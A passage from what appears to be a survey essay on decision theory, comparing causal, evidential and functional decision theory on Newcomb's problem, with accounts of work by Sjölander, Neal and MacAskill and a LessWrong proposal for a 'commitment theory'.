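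This is a helpful way to describe the disagreement, but an agent in front of the boxes still has to choose. Learning that two-boxing is the better act and that one-boxing comes from the better theory doesn't tell her which to do. Greene thinks the rational act is the one that the more successful theory recommends, for the reason he gave about rationality being a hindrance. Parfit's followers will say that the rational act is two-boxing, because it is the better act.

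Varying the decision theory also does not go as far as policy-level choice. If the prediction came before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can affect it, and Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent instead of her rationality. Policy-level choice with timeless counterfactuals, however, would still favour one-boxing. The two approaches also differ in counterfactual mugging. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* points out that if the coin was always going to land tails, someone who evaluates dispositions after learning this will see no benefit in being disposed to pay. To see a benefit, she has to evaluate them by beliefs she no longer holds. Determinism does matter here, because it means the winning side of the bet was never a real possibility.

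### Whether changing the theory changes the forecast

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states the experiment on decision theories precisely. He imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to adopt one decision theory, perhaps through education, and asks which theory would lead to the highest average utility.

His model of Newcomb's problem includes the agent's decision theory, her beliefs, her act, the forecast and a set of background factors such as age, sex and education. The background factors can influence both her theory and the forecast. Her theory may also influence the forecast directly, for example through eye movements or brain activity that the predictor can measure. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. If everyone adopts theory d, the average payoff is

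x · P(two-boxing under d) + z · (1 − P(forecast of two-boxing under d))

Under CDT everyone takes both boxes. Under EDT everyone takes one, provided that the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises when the population follows CDT instead of EDT. CDT then gives the higher average payoff if

Δ < x / z

With the usual prizes, x / z is 0.001. EDT therefore does better if changing people's theory shifts the probability of the forecast by more than 0.1 percentage points.

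Suppose the predictor uses only people's age and education, and expects half of the population to take both boxes. Teaching everyone CDT or EDT doesn't change the forecasts, so people average $501,000 if they all learn CDT and $500,000 if they all learn EDT. Now suppose the predictor can detect which theory people learned, and forecasts two-boxing for 99% of those trained in CDT and 1% of those trained in EDT. People then average $11,000 with CDT and $990,000 with EDT.

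If education strongly influenced which theory people followed, the first predictor could have had an excellent record before the policy-maker intervened. So the predictor's accuracy doesn't determine which theory does better, and accuracy is all the usual story specifies. The argument from wealth needs a predictor that would remain accurate if people changed how they decide.

Sjölander also proves that CDT never does worse than EDT by this measure if the agents' relevant beliefs are correct and their theory affects their utility only through their acts. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because the agents' theory may affect the forecast. Under the same conditions, the best theory is what he calls personal decision theory, on which each agent should maximise her own utility rather than the average for people in her population. For example, if smoking benefits most people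 but harms some, only those who benefit should smoke. Like CDT, personal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

In Sjölander's model, the agent's characteristics and circumstances fully determine her act, but his comparison uses only averages and probabilities. It also applies to someone who can change a population before the forecasts are made. A person already looking at the boxes can't do this, and a causalist will say that her choice should depend on what she can still affect.

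### Predictors that could exist

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) thinks the debate has lasted 57 years because people have discussed predictors without asking how they could work. He argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works and that CDT is correct in every case.

He first argues that Newcomb's problem doesn't require an extraordinary predictor. EDT and CDT disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance, and a predictor could do that well using only statistics about the agent's group, since groups of people differ in almost every habit. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take just one.

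The difficulty is that the agent may know enough about herself to infer the forecast. Neal discusses a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which a game-show oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, then makes a forecast. If she is one and knows that most of her colleagues take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Under both theories, she should then take both boxes, as she should when the boxes are transparent.

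Neal tries to repair the story by making her a new student and former military intelligence officer who hasn't heard her colleagues' views. Her own choice could then be evidence of what philosophy students usually do. But she may also think her unusual background makes her a poor example of a philosophy student, so that the oracle's general accuracy doesn't apply to her. In a real Newcomb problem, nothing she knows about herself changes how accurate she expects the forecast of her choice to be. Neal argues that someone with enough money and few ethical scruples could set up such a problem.

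Neal thinks it is clear that the agent should take both boxes in these realistic situations. To make this more persuasive, he introduces a simpler "impersonal" Newcomb problem that links everyday causal reasoning to the standard case. He thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma and voting in a large election are closer to this impersonal problem, and he recommends defecting and not voting, given the usual assumptions about people's motives. His examples make the causal intuition more vivid, but they don't refute an evidentialist, who can accept that such predictors are possible and still point out that one-boxers would be richer on average.

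He also argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. If that simulation would be conscious, the agent might herself be the simulation, so CDT recommends taking only one box. If the predictor combines several unreliable simulations, she may do best by choosing at random.

FDT plausibly makes similar recommendations for both kinds of predictor. MacAskill observes that a predictor might simply know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Such a predictor isn't running the agent's decision procedure or anything like it, so FDT would seem to treat the connection as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends one-boxing on the assumption that the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure, so its defence doesn't apply to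 a predictor that goes by nationality. Neal's realistic cases therefore count against EDT much more than against FDT.

MacAskill thinks this is a weakness in FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. He also argues that it makes FDT's advice jump arbitrarily. One could start with a lesion that affects both the agent's choice and the contents of the box, then gradually make the process more like a person making a prediction. At some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. Sjölander's comparison also switches at a particular value of Δ, but the two theories have equal average payoffs at that value, so a tiny difference in Δ doesn't matter. A defender of FDT would need a similar way to treat dependence as a matter of degree.

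### A theory of commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* proposes a different compromise. Everyone agrees that it is good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail, so the post suggests that people make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study how people should bind their future selves to be irrational. A hitchhiker who has made the commitment pays in the city because she can't bring herself to do otherwise, even though she may think paying is irrational.

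The post claims that this gives the same practical advice as FDT without any strange claims about the past. It also offers a psychological account of how someone could follow that advice in Bomb. The agent takes the left box out of loyalty to her past self, much as someone gets up early because she told herself to the night before. The agent doesn't persuade herself that the bomb isn't there.

This explains why someone might act on a policy, but it gives her no new reason to do so when she has to act. A person facing a bomb can agree that the commitment was worth making and still ask why she should keep it. The post also calls the commitment tautologically beneficial, which seems too strong. Committing now can improve only future forecasts, or at least ones that respond to whether she commits. If somebody made the forecast last year from her school records, CDT gives her no reason to include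 one-boxing in the commitment.

A commenter whom the post's author calls "Wei", evidently Wei Dai, raised a more basic objection. He thought it was more important to settle what "rational" means than to make the recommendations easier to accept. Until someone had ruled out the more elegant account that an agent should do what is rational at all times, he didn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational. He also worried that the compromise would win agreement in the short run but leave people with more confused concepts later.

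The author replied that rationality could have two parts, one concerned with choice and the other with commitment. This fits the distinction between what varies with a choice and how much an agent chooses at once, and neither part would have to be irrational. But the proposal then no longer avoids the dispute, since an agent who sees the bomb still needs to know which part should decide. The author doesn't favour the proposal and expects it to fail in the end, because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions. It was meant to let the two sides agree about what to do before they argue about why.
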